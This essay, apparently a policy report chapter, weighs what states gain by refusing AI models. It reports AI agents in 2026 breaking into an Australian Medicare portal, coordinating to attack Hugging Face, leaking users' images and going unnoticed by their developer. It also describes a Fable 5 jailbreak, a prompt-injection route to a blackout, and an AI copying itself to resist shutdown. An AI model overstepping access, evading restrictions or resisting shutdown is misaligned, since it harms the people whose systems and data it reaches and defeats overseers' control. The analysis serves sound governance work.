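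They also did not know everything OpenAI's agents had done elsewhere. When the government announced the breach, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the agents' contact with three other Australian websites "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But OpenAI later said that agents had obtained system logs from a crime statistics service in New South Wales, and survey totals from Victoria's health department that they may not have been entitled to see.

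### Why a refusal had nothing to act on

The model in the Medicare portal was experimental, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. Nobody in Australia could buy or use it. It almost certainly ran abroad, since OpenAI is an American company and the Australian government was still trying to persuade such firms to train their models in Australia.

A national refusal of the model would therefore not have reached the agent. A market order would have had no effect because there was no sale to stop. A network block on ChatGPT would have stopped Australians from sending requests to OpenAI, but it would not have prevented an agent abroad from sending requests to a public website in Australia.

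If Australia had barred every OpenAI product a year earlier, the portal would still have been open to researchers around the world, and the agent could still have found it. The ban might have had a small indirect effect. OpenAI wants its training questions to resemble those that users ask, so with no Australian customers it might have asked fewer about Australia. But users elsewhere could still ask about Australia, such as a student in London who wants to know what Victoria spends on skin medicines.

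Refusing a model can prevent other losses of control. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's digital intelligence agency, described an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. If the assistant's user was in Australia, the harm was local, and refusing the model might have prevented it.

OpenAI's review also found at least 53 cases in which agents took private images from ChatGPT users' sessions and sent them to outside parties, according to BusinessToday's *US agencies hit as OpenAI bots bypass website security controls*. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, but not to have their images sent to others. If a country had refused ChatGPT before its residents uploaded any images, it would have protected those who complied with the refusal, even though it had no control over the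 agents.

### Hugging Face and more than 100 notices

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only because its agents committed a more serious one in July, when they attacked Hugging Face. The company then began checking its earlier training and tests for similar behaviour.

About 1,200 agents took part in the test that led to the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet, but they exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages, and about 700 joined the attack. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that the model behind the attack, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, was not intended for public release.

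OpenAI at first also named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A country can keep that model out of its market, but OpenAI can still run its own copy in a test.

OpenAI was also slow to notice this attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) recounts that people familiar with the investigation told Reuters the company learned of it only after somebody had notified the FBI. OpenAI later admitted that early signs of misbehaviour could have led it to respond sooner.

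By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Not all of them had suffered a serious break-in. In the United States, for instance, OpenAI said that the information its agents had sought from the Census Bureau and other agencies was public. Collins (2026) reports in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* that agents hijacked a wiki forum in Germany.

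The count may rise, because OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems, told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none.

### Rules where agents are trained

The United States, as the host state, could regulate OpenAI's training and tests directly. Such rules might require changes like those OpenAI made or promised after the attacks. The company promised to isolate its test environments better and restrict internet access. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitored models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet.

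These measures would probably have exposed the Medicare breach much earlier, but they might not have prevented it. KBC reported that the new monitoring helped OpenAI notify New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours, so agents were still getting into systems they should not have entered.

The host state may not have known much more than Australia did. In July, The National (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the White House or federal cybersecurity agencies had been told about the Hugging Face attack. The FBI declined to comment.

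Australia has no authority to inspect a laboratory in San Francisco, but it could host some training. Its security agencies want AI companies to train models in the country because this would give the government "access and influence". The parliamentary inquiry proposed that independent evaluators work inside the laboratories with access similar to an employee's. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final report, adds that laboratories abroad might meet the same requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. The companies, and probably their governments, would have to cooperate.

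### How much sooner Australia could have known

Services Australia did not know about the breach for 83 days. For the first 54 days, OpenAI had apparently not recorded it either. For the remaining 29, OpenAI knew but had not told the agency.

If the law had required OpenAI to report a breach within three days of discovering it, the email would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did, but Services Australia would still have gone 57 days without knowing about the breach. If OpenAI had also been monitoring its agents in real time, the agency could have known within three days of the breach. A duty to notify therefore works much better when the developer must also monitor its agents.

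In September, OpenAI disclosed six other incidents and adopted a voluntary reporting timetable (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*). Kwon said the company would support mandatory reporting because it would then know what governments expected.

Australia plans to make reporting compulsory. It set up a task force after the breach, and on 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its agencies. It also announced a new AI safety regulator. The September briefing that rated the breach as low in impact had also described it as having no regulatory implications.

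The plan would require developers of frontier models to maintain security controls throughout development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations and notify the government rapidly of incidents. Developers that fail to do so would face "significant penalties". The legislation is due in 2027. Albanese had already promised national AI standards in July, before he knew of the breach, so only part of the plan is a response to it.

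How well the reporting duty works will depend partly on whether regulators may punish a company on the basis of what it reports. The inquiry recommended limiting such punishment so that companies would not hide incidents, though regulators could still impose penalties after investigating independently.

Another question is which companies the duty covers. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the proposed rules as applying to frontier AI companies "that wish to operate in Australia". OpenAI does, and after the breach it promised money for Australian cyber defences. But if Australia refused all of a developer's models, that developer might fall outside the duty even though its agents could still reach Australian websites.

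### Criminal and civil liability

The Australian Federal Police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not started an investigation. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. Hacking offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, so they are hard to apply when an AI agent breaks in without being told to.

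To close this gap, the rapid review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it had developed did something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would have to examine the company's precautions instead of looking for an employee who intended the break-in. The offence could cover an unreleased model, but Australia would still have to enforce any penalty against a foreign firm.

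A civil claim could recover the cost of investigating the breach and repairing the portal. In this case, that cost would probably be small compared with what OpenAI was already spending on its own review.

### Better-defended systems

Australia could improve its own websites without OpenAI's cooperation. The agent failed to get past the access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare, then succeeded at the Medicare portal, an old system that the government now wants to replace. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated". The institute's good protection may have led the agent to try the weaker portal, so a government has to protect all of its systems, not only the important ones.

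Much of the work is routine. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to accept brief outages to repair flaws faster, and to make a named executive responsible for AI risks. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports on another official advisory, which says government bodies can stay protected without the most advanced models. These precautions also work against attackers who use AI, wherever they are.

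In his speech *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Albanese warned that keeping out of AI altogether would deprive the country of AI's benefits and leave it open to "risks created elsewhere". The Medicare breach fits his second point. But it does not show that Australia should admit every model, because it has no bearing on the harm a model may do to its own users.

### Does EU law cover a model that never leaves the laboratory?

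Uuk notes that in November the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents and about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Commission's power to do more than ask depends partly on whether the AI Act covers models that a developer uses only internally.

There is a good case that the Act doesn't cover a model OpenAI never intends to sell, because such a model seems to fit two exclusions. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for that work before their release.

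The Commission can cite Article 55, which requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use. A company that sells one model in Europe does not obviously owe this duty for a different model that it keeps in its laboratory. But if it later sells the second model there, the Commission could argue that the duty also covered risks from that model's development.

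The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, exempt a provider's own model when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. If an agent copied patients' records in Europe, the developer could hardly claim that nobody's rights were affected. The Medicare agent did not copy patients' records, so an identical breach in Europe would be a difficult case for the Commission.

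The Commission's spokesman says the Act can apply from the testing phase onwards, but the text is unclear about models that stay in the laboratory. The EU could remove the doubt by amending the Act to cover internal use explicitly.

### A system its developer cannot stop

In the extreme form of loss of control, an AI system would keep running after its developer tried to shut it down. It might copy itself to computers in other countries and pay for them with stolen money. The 2026 incidents involved some of the steps that could lead to this, but not the last one.

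| Step towards the extreme case | Medicare portal, June | Hugging Face, July |
|---|---|---|
| The system acts outside its instructions | Yes | Yes |
| It gets around restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Many agents work together | Not reported | Yes, about 700 |
| The developer fails to notice at the time | Yes, apparently for nearly eight weeks | Yes, at first |
| The system keeps running after the developer tries to stop it | Not reported | Not reported |

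A government can seize computers on its own territory, but copies of such a system elsewhere could still reach anything the country connects to the internet, as the Medicare agent did. To keep them out, the government would have to disconnect the country from the internet, which would disrupt its own banks and hospitals. Even then, copies might already be running inside the country, and those abroad could still harm it, for example by disabling its foreign suppliers. A country that had kept the model out of its essential services would be less exposed, but it would still depend on other states to shut down the copies abroad.

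Experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophic loss of control is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed AI researchers in 2023. One group estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 10%. Another group estimated the chance of the same outcome from AI advances of any kind. Their median answer was 5%, although the broader question should have produced an answer at least as high. These figures are therefore rough, and researchers who know how to build AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects.

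In a 2025 exercise, 64 Australian experts judged that four of five AI threats had at least a realistic chance of causing harm in Australia within five years. *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (EIN Presswire, 2025), which announced the results, gives no probability for an AI system that nobody can stop.

The Medicare breach is good evidence of how a loss of control can begin. The agent had an ordinary research question and no hostile instructions, yet it broke into a government system, and its developer apparently failed to notice for weeks. The breach makes such a scenario harder to call far-fetched than it was before 2026. More than 100 organisations were notified, so it is also hard to dismiss the breach as a single faulty test.

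The breach is much weaker evidence about how bad a loss of control could become. Even if no AI system could survive its developer's attempts to shut it down, we would still expect some careless agents to get into old websites, so the breach gives us little reason to change our estimate of the extreme case. The small amount of damage is not much comfort either, because OpenAI did not limit it. The damage was small because the agent was looking for medicine statistics and the portal it entered held no patients' records.

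## A refusal by the developer's own state: the US order on Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched both off for customers everywhere, including Americans. Australia had no such power over an American developer when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal six days later.

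### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and Anthropic released both on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

The order came in a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Its central demand, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that Anthropic obtain a licence before supplying either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person. That included foreigners living in the United States, among them some of Anthropic's employees. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality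 in that time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Its other models stayed available.

The reported trigger was a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that researchers at Amazon used one to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), he says that Amodei refused and that the government then reluctantly issued the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, says that officials had given the company only verbal evidence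 of a narrow jailbreak.

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick gave another reason in his letter, the fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, lists two more theories. Some people attributed the order to Anthropic's sharing of a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company, and others to its long quarrel with the government over military uses of Claude. The jailbreak is the best-supported explanation, because both Anthropic and Sacks describe it.

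| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The US government issues its order, and Anthropic switches off both models |
| 26 June | The government lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

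To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, according to a letter from Lutnick quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The company also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

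American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes them as government organisations, while Anthropic calls them "US organizations". When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

### Why one order worked in every country

When Italy refused ChatGPT, OpenAI withdrew it there but kept serving France. The US order applied to the developer and its machines, so every country lost Fable 5 at once. A VPN could not restore access, because ordinary customers could not use the model in any country.

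The order was so effective partly by accident. As written, it left American citizens free to use both models, but Anthropic could not check nationality, so it stopped serving them too. Had it kept serving them, a hacker abroad could have tried to buy or borrow an American's account. Developers may have better identity checks by the next such order. Fewer innocent customers would then lose access, but foreign attackers could get access more easily.

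The order also applied to access by foreigners, so Anthropic's American staff could apparently have kept running the models in the laboratory. The order would have done little to prevent an accident like the Medicare breach. A host state needs rules on training and testing to prevent accidents of that kind.

The order's legal basis was uncertain too. American export law covers sending controlled technology abroad. It also covers releasing such technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer and never sees the model's parameters or code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

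The government would probably respond that a foreign laboratory could ask Fable 5 huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies (distillation). But its case looks weak because export law does not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code. A company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. If a court accepted such a challenge, the government could still stop Anthropic from sending Fable 5's parameters abroad, but it would need another legal power to stop Anthropic from answering foreigners' questions.

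### How much harm the order could prevent

The formula used for an engineered pandemic also works for a host state, but with very different inputs. Reach can be 1 for harm that outsiders do with the model, because the order applies to users in every country. Evasion can be low, say 0.1, because someone could still steal the model's parameters or misuse an approved organisation's account. The amount of harm the order prevents then depends on how many attackers switch to another model.

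| Substitution | Calculation | Protected share |
|---|---|---|
| Half of harmful use moves to other models | 1 × 0.9 × 0.5 | 45% |
| Nine-tenths moves | 1 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 9% |
| All of it moves | 1 × 0.9 × 0 | 0% |

In the pandemic example, a country with 1% of the world's would-be attackers prevents 0.1% of the harm by refusing a model at home. With these inputs, an order from the host state prevents 90 times as much harm, even if nine-tenths of the harmful use moves elsewhere.

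Anthropic's main objection to the order was, in effect, that substitution was close to 1. It tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw. If that is right, an attacker who wanted this kind of help lost almost nothing when Fable 5 went offline.

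But Anthropic tested only what Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5, which may be less than a jailbroken Fable 5 could do. The government thought the danger was greater. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks described a bypass of the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. An attacker who had gained those abilities through Fable 5 could not have found another model as capable, so substitution might have been 0.5 or lower.

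The available evidence supports Anthropic. Before the release, the company, outside testers and the American and British governments had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, nobody had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of cyber abilities. It also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's own testing body, later examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic is defending its own product, but Lutnick's letter contained no technical evidence against these claims.

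The government may still have had reason to act before it knew how serious the jailbreak was. Suppose officials saw a 20% chance that it gave access to Mythos's full abilities, which would cause 100 units of harm, and an 80% chance that it was minor, which would cause 10. If the order prevents 45% of the harm in the serious case and 9% in the minor one, it prevents 9.7 units on average, and 9 of those come from the serious case. A short suspension while experts check can make sense even when the jailbreak is probably minor. Once tests have made the serious case unlikely, there is much less reason to continue the suspension.

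Anthropic feared that the order would lead to a longer-lasting rule. It argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases if the same standard applied to every developer. But it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models under a clear legal process.

The new classifier stayed in place after the order ended and applied to users in every country, much as OpenAI's opt-out form had helped people outside Italy. It may not have prevented much harm, though, because Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. The classifier also interrupts more harmless programming work than before. The promise to let officials test future models and their safeguards before release is probably more useful, because officials could then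 find a serious jailbreak before the public had access.

### What security teams lost

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restrictions. More than 80 security executives and experts had signed it by Sunday 14 June, and nearly 150 by the following Tuesday. They included people from Adobe, Zoom and the security firm Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The letter argued that other leading models had the same weakness and that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Stamos also warned of a precedent that would bar American models from defensive security research.

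However, if other models can do what Fable 5 did, defenders can switch to them as easily as attackers can. In that case, losing Fable 5 for 19 days caused most security teams little trouble beyond having to switch.

The letter's case is much stronger for Mythos 5. Only vetted partners had it, so taking it away deprived defenders of an advantage that attackers did not have. The American organisations on the government's list waited two weeks for it. Foreign partners waited longer, and European banks and authorities had already spent two months asking for the earlier Mythos Preview.

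This defensive loss could outweigh the order's protection. The order would make people less safe if it prevented 9 units of harm but security teams failed to stop another 10 because they lacked the models. The government could have avoided part of that loss by restricting only Fable 5, the model with the reported jailbreak, and leaving Mythos 5 with the vetted partners from the start.

James Lewis, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, wrote that "the ban was irrelevant". Much commercial software has flaws that hackers can exploit, and the order did nothing to fix them. He also thought that at least four other countries have hacking abilities equal or close to America's. He added that China had recently announced two or three programs as good as Mythos at finding vulnerabilities.

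Lewis's argument is strongest against Lutnick's stated reason for the order, because foreign military intelligence services are among the users most likely to have their own tools, while a criminal gang has fewer alternatives. Lewis also says that AI has no real-world examples of harm comparable to those from missiles or chemical weapons. If he means that governments have only hypothetical attacks to consider, he goes too far, because the GTG-1002 hackers had already used Claude to break into several organisations.

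The order's defenders said more about the need for control than about this jailbreak. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and did not have to. Mike Britton of Abnormal AI, a security company, told ITPro that limiting Mythos to vetted American organisations was the right approach because it brought security benefits without creating new risks. That is a good argument for restricting Mythos 5, but it does little to justify withdrawing Fable 5 from the public.

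### Open models catch up within months

A host state can switch off a model only while the developer controls every copy. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's parameters on 9 June, the order three days later could not have stopped people abroad from running their own copies.

Keeping one model closed also does not stop other developers from publishing an equally good one. In May, the research institute Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of overall ability, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind in cyber abilities. AISI (2026) had estimated that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind in the same area.

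| Estimate | What it measures | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

The rows use different tests, so the larger figure in the last row does not mean that open models are falling further behind. AISI thought the cyber gap had narrowed from a range of six to ten months for earlier open models. But public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a measured lag of four months nearer eight.

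During those months, other models are only partial substitutes. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models. This gap counts against Lewis's claim that the order was irrelevant, at least for attackers who depend on publicly available models.

A longer order would lose much of its effect as open models improved. Suppose half of harmful use moves elsewhere at first, and nine-tenths once an open model has caught up. The order then prevents 45% of the harm before the open model catches up and 9% afterwards. If catching up takes four months, the order prevents an average of 21% of the harm over its first year. If it takes six and a half months, the average is about 29%.

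The protection could fade sooner than the lag suggests. Anyone who misuses Fable 5 has to get past its safeguards, but someone with a copy of an open model may be able to remove its safeguards altogether. An attacker might therefore prefer a weaker model that complies to a stronger one that usually refuses.

GLM-5.3 can already do serious damage. In a test that Epoch AI published on 29 October, it turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It succeeded for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

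### China's plans to restrict its own models

Many of the open models that could replace a closed American one come from China, whose government has begun to consider export controls of its own. The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* recounts a Reuters report from July that officials had discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. In May, an expert panel had suggested that developers keep the most sensitive models unpublished or restrict them to use in China.

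The government's draft of 16 October is milder. It would add 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them related to AI. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict exports of core technology, such as weights and source code, for certain models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the size and ranking thresholds as separate from the data condition, a reading that would cover more models.

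The draft has large gaps. It does not cover open-source technology that is already public, and the government promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for other open-source exports. Foreigners, including attackers, could also keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. The American order cut off that kind of remote use for Anthropic's customers.

The two ministries behind the draft took comments until 15 November, but one part was already in force. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that since October companies have had to register planned exports of the listed technologies, such as foreign sales or licensing. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not cutting off its open models for now but is making clear that it can.

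Stricter Chinese rules could make an American order more effective. If China stopped its companies from publishing their best new models, and no other country's developers filled the gap, fewer of the people who lost an American model would find a substitute. If substitution fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the order's protection would rise from 9% to 45%. Models that are already public, such as GLM-5.3, would limit the gain.

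### What other governments could not decide

America's allies mostly worried about losing access to the models. ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a digest by an Australian think tank, cites a report that the US government did not intend to exempt even the other G7 members. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared dependence on a few AI models with the weaknesses that the 2008 financial crisis exposed. Froman thought foreign users faced an unattractive choice between American models they could lose at any time and domestic or open models, largely Chinese, that were slightly less capable.

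Those governments also had no say in how much danger the models posed to their residents. On 12 June, for example, security staff at a hospital in Munich lost access to Fable 5, as did attackers around the world, although the German government had decided nothing. Both could use it again on 1 July because officials in Washington were satisfied with Anthropic's new safeguards. If the German government had thought those safeguards too weak, it could have sought to keep Fable 5 off the German market, but an attacker in another country would still have regained access that day.

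## What a state that refuses alone can still gain

Most countries host no developer of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Their governments can refuse a model at home, but they can't switch it off worldwide, as the United States did with Fable 5. A supporter of refusing alone could claim six gains: fewer attackers at home, less dependence on the model, time to prepare, pressure on the developer, information for others, and protection of other countries. A government can get several of these gains without a general refusal, and some of the six don't protect against harm that begins abroad.

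### Fewer attackers at home

A refusal makes a model harder to get for residents who would misuse it against people at home or abroad. It works best on those who depend on easy access and have no equally good substitute. But the number of people it stops is a poor measure of the harm it prevents, because the most dangerous people are also the hardest to stop.

Suppose a country has 100 would-be attackers. Ninety are impulsive, and each would do 1 unit of harm with the model. The other ten are determined, and each would do 50 units, for a total of 590. If the refusal stops half of the impulsive attackers and one of the determined ones, it stops 46 people but prevents only 95 units, or 16% of the harm. The refusal does not affect attackers in other countries.

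A refusal could also make some attackers harder to detect. If a domestic hacker responds by running an open-weight model on his own computer, no company can spot him and warn his targets the way Anthropic did with the GTG-1002 hackers. This matters less if he would have chosen an open model anyway to avoid the safeguards on a closed one.

### Keeping models out of essential services

AI can also do harm from inside a country's own systems. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) lists energy grids among the systems that increasingly contain AI and warns that a local failure in closely connected infrastructure can spread quickly. If a state keeps a model out of its grid's control room, the model can't fail there, and an attacker can't turn it against the operator.

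If a grid operator lets an AI agent open and close switches, an attacker abroad who wants to cause a blackout may no longer have to steal an engineer's password and learn how the control system works. He can hide instructions in a maintenance report the agent reads, and the agent may carry them out using its own permissions. This technique is called prompt injection. The agent could also cause a blackout by mistake. The operator could also lose access to the agent without warning, as Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and this would be dangerous if the engineers had stopped practising manual control.

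Without the agent, an attacker has to break in by older methods, and may still succeed. The operator also loses the agent's help, such as early warning of a failing transformer. The invented figures below compare three arrangements: no agent, an agent connected to the switches, and an agent that can read data and give advice but has no connection to the switches.

| Expected blackouts in 100 years | No agent | Agent operates the switches | Agent only advises |
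|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker breaks in without using the agent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent makes a mistake or an attacker misuses it | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| The operator misses an ordinary fault | 3 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 3.4 |

Refusing the model prevents both blackouts that the agent would cause. Letting the agent advise the operator but not control the switches prevents 1.8 of them, or 90%, and the operator keeps most of the help with ordinary faults. In this example, the grid is safer with the agent as an adviser than with no agent. Refusal would be better only if the agent's advice prevented fewer than 0.2 blackouts.

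A restriction on use can also cover every model. If the government refuses one model, the grid operator may give a rival model the same permissions. A rule that no AI system may operate a grid switch without an engineer's approval covers both. It also lets shops and schools keep using a model that poses no danger to the grid when used there.

Both measures depend on the government knowing where the models are. An operator may buy foreign software without realising that it contains a model. The grid may also be connected to a neighbouring country's grid, where an agent does control the switches. Tran argues that even well-governed states remain exposed through shared infrastructure and supply chains. Still, this is the most dependable of the six gains, because the systems at risk are under the government's own authority.

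### Time to prepare

A country that refuses a model can gain some time before its residents misuse the model or its essential services come to rely on it. The refusal doesn't delay attackers abroad. New Zealand gained time by keeping the coronavirus out, but refusing a model doesn't keep out a virus that someone elsewhere used the model to make.

The delay in domestic misuse may also be short, because open-weight models catch up within months. If the government spends a year deciding what to do, much of the delay will be over before it acts.

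Suppose 200 hospitals need backup systems to keep working during a cyberattack, and the health ministry can equip 25 a month. If the ministry starts on the day of the refusal, 150 hospitals have backups after six months. If it spends the first five months after the same refusal on consultations, only 25 do.

The ministry could also have started this work without refusing anything. A refusal helps only if it frees people or money for the work, for instance because regulators no longer have to supervise the model's use. But the hospitals' security teams would have to prepare without the model unless the government exempted them. A government that refuses a model to gain time should therefore publish what it will do with that time and the date the refusal ends.

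### Pressure on the developer

A developer may make its model safer so it can sell it in the refusing state. Suppose the change would cost the company €50 million a year. It will probably agree if it makes a yearly profit of €200 million in that country, and probably leave if it makes €5 million. The state's influence also depends on how much the developer wants to be in its market, which is why Italy had more influence over OpenAI than over DeepSeek.

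The change reduces cross-border harm only if it applies in other countries too. A developer may prefer to make a local version, as X did when it stopped Grok from generating certain images in places where they were illegal but not elsewhere. Attackers abroad would then still have the original. Some safety measures have no local version, though. A company that agrees to monitor its agents during training can't do so only for Belgium, so everyone benefits if Belgium persuades it. But such measures may be expensive, and few countries have a market large enough to secure them alone.

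A government loses this influence if the developer leaves for good. The government then has nothing more to withhold, and some of its laws may no longer apply to the company, as could happen with Australia's planned duty to report AI incidents. A government that wants to change a developer's conduct should say what the company must do to return. A refusal meant to be permanent is unlikely to put much pressure on the developer.

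### Information for others

By refusing a model, a state might warn other governments that the model is dangerous. A refusal alone is weak evidence of danger, because governments also refuse models for commercial or diplomatic reasons. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a government refuses 80 of those but also 360 of the 900 safe ones. Only 80 of the 440 models it refuses are dangerous, so a neighbour that learns of a refusal should raise its estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 18%.

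The neighbour can learn much more from published test results. If a test is positive for 80 of the 100 dangerous models and only 45 of the 900 safe ones, then 80 of the 125 positive results are correct. After a positive result, the neighbour should put the chance that the model is dangerous at 64%.

The refusing state can provide this information only if it has skilled testers and access to the model. Developers can be slow to give access, as the EU found with Mythos, so the tests should come before the refusal. The government must also leave out details that would help an attacker.

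A government can publish tests of a model without refusing it. Britain's AI Security Institute described in detail what Mythos Preview could do, though Britain had not refused the model. Refusing the model as well may show that a government believes its results enough to act on them, but other countries gain much more from the results themselves.

### Lives saved abroad

Some of the attackers a refusal stops would have harmed people in other countries. In the pandemic example, a country with 1% of the world's would-be attackers averts 0.1 expected deaths a year at home by refusing a model. If it also has 1% of the world's population, and the virus is equally deadly everywhere, the refusal averts about 10 expected deaths a year worldwide, 9.9 of them abroad.

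This makes the refusal look a hundred times more valuable to a government that counts foreign lives equally. At €5 million for each death averted, the benefit rises from €500,000 to €50 million a year, or about 60 cents per resident in a country of 80 million. In the more pessimistic example, with a 1% yearly chance of a million deaths at home, it rises to €5 billion, or about €60 per resident. A government that cared equally about foreigners and thought the chance of such a pandemic was this high might reasonably refuse the model. But it would also have to count the foreign patients its researchers could have helped by using the model.

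### The no-harm rule

International law already gives governments some responsibility for harm that crosses their borders. The best-known case concerned a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, in Canada, whose sulphur dioxide fumes drifted into Washington State. InforMEA, an online collection of environmental law, records that an international tribunal awarded $78,000 in 1938 for damage between 1932 and 1937. In 1941, the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. The tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct, although a private company ran it.

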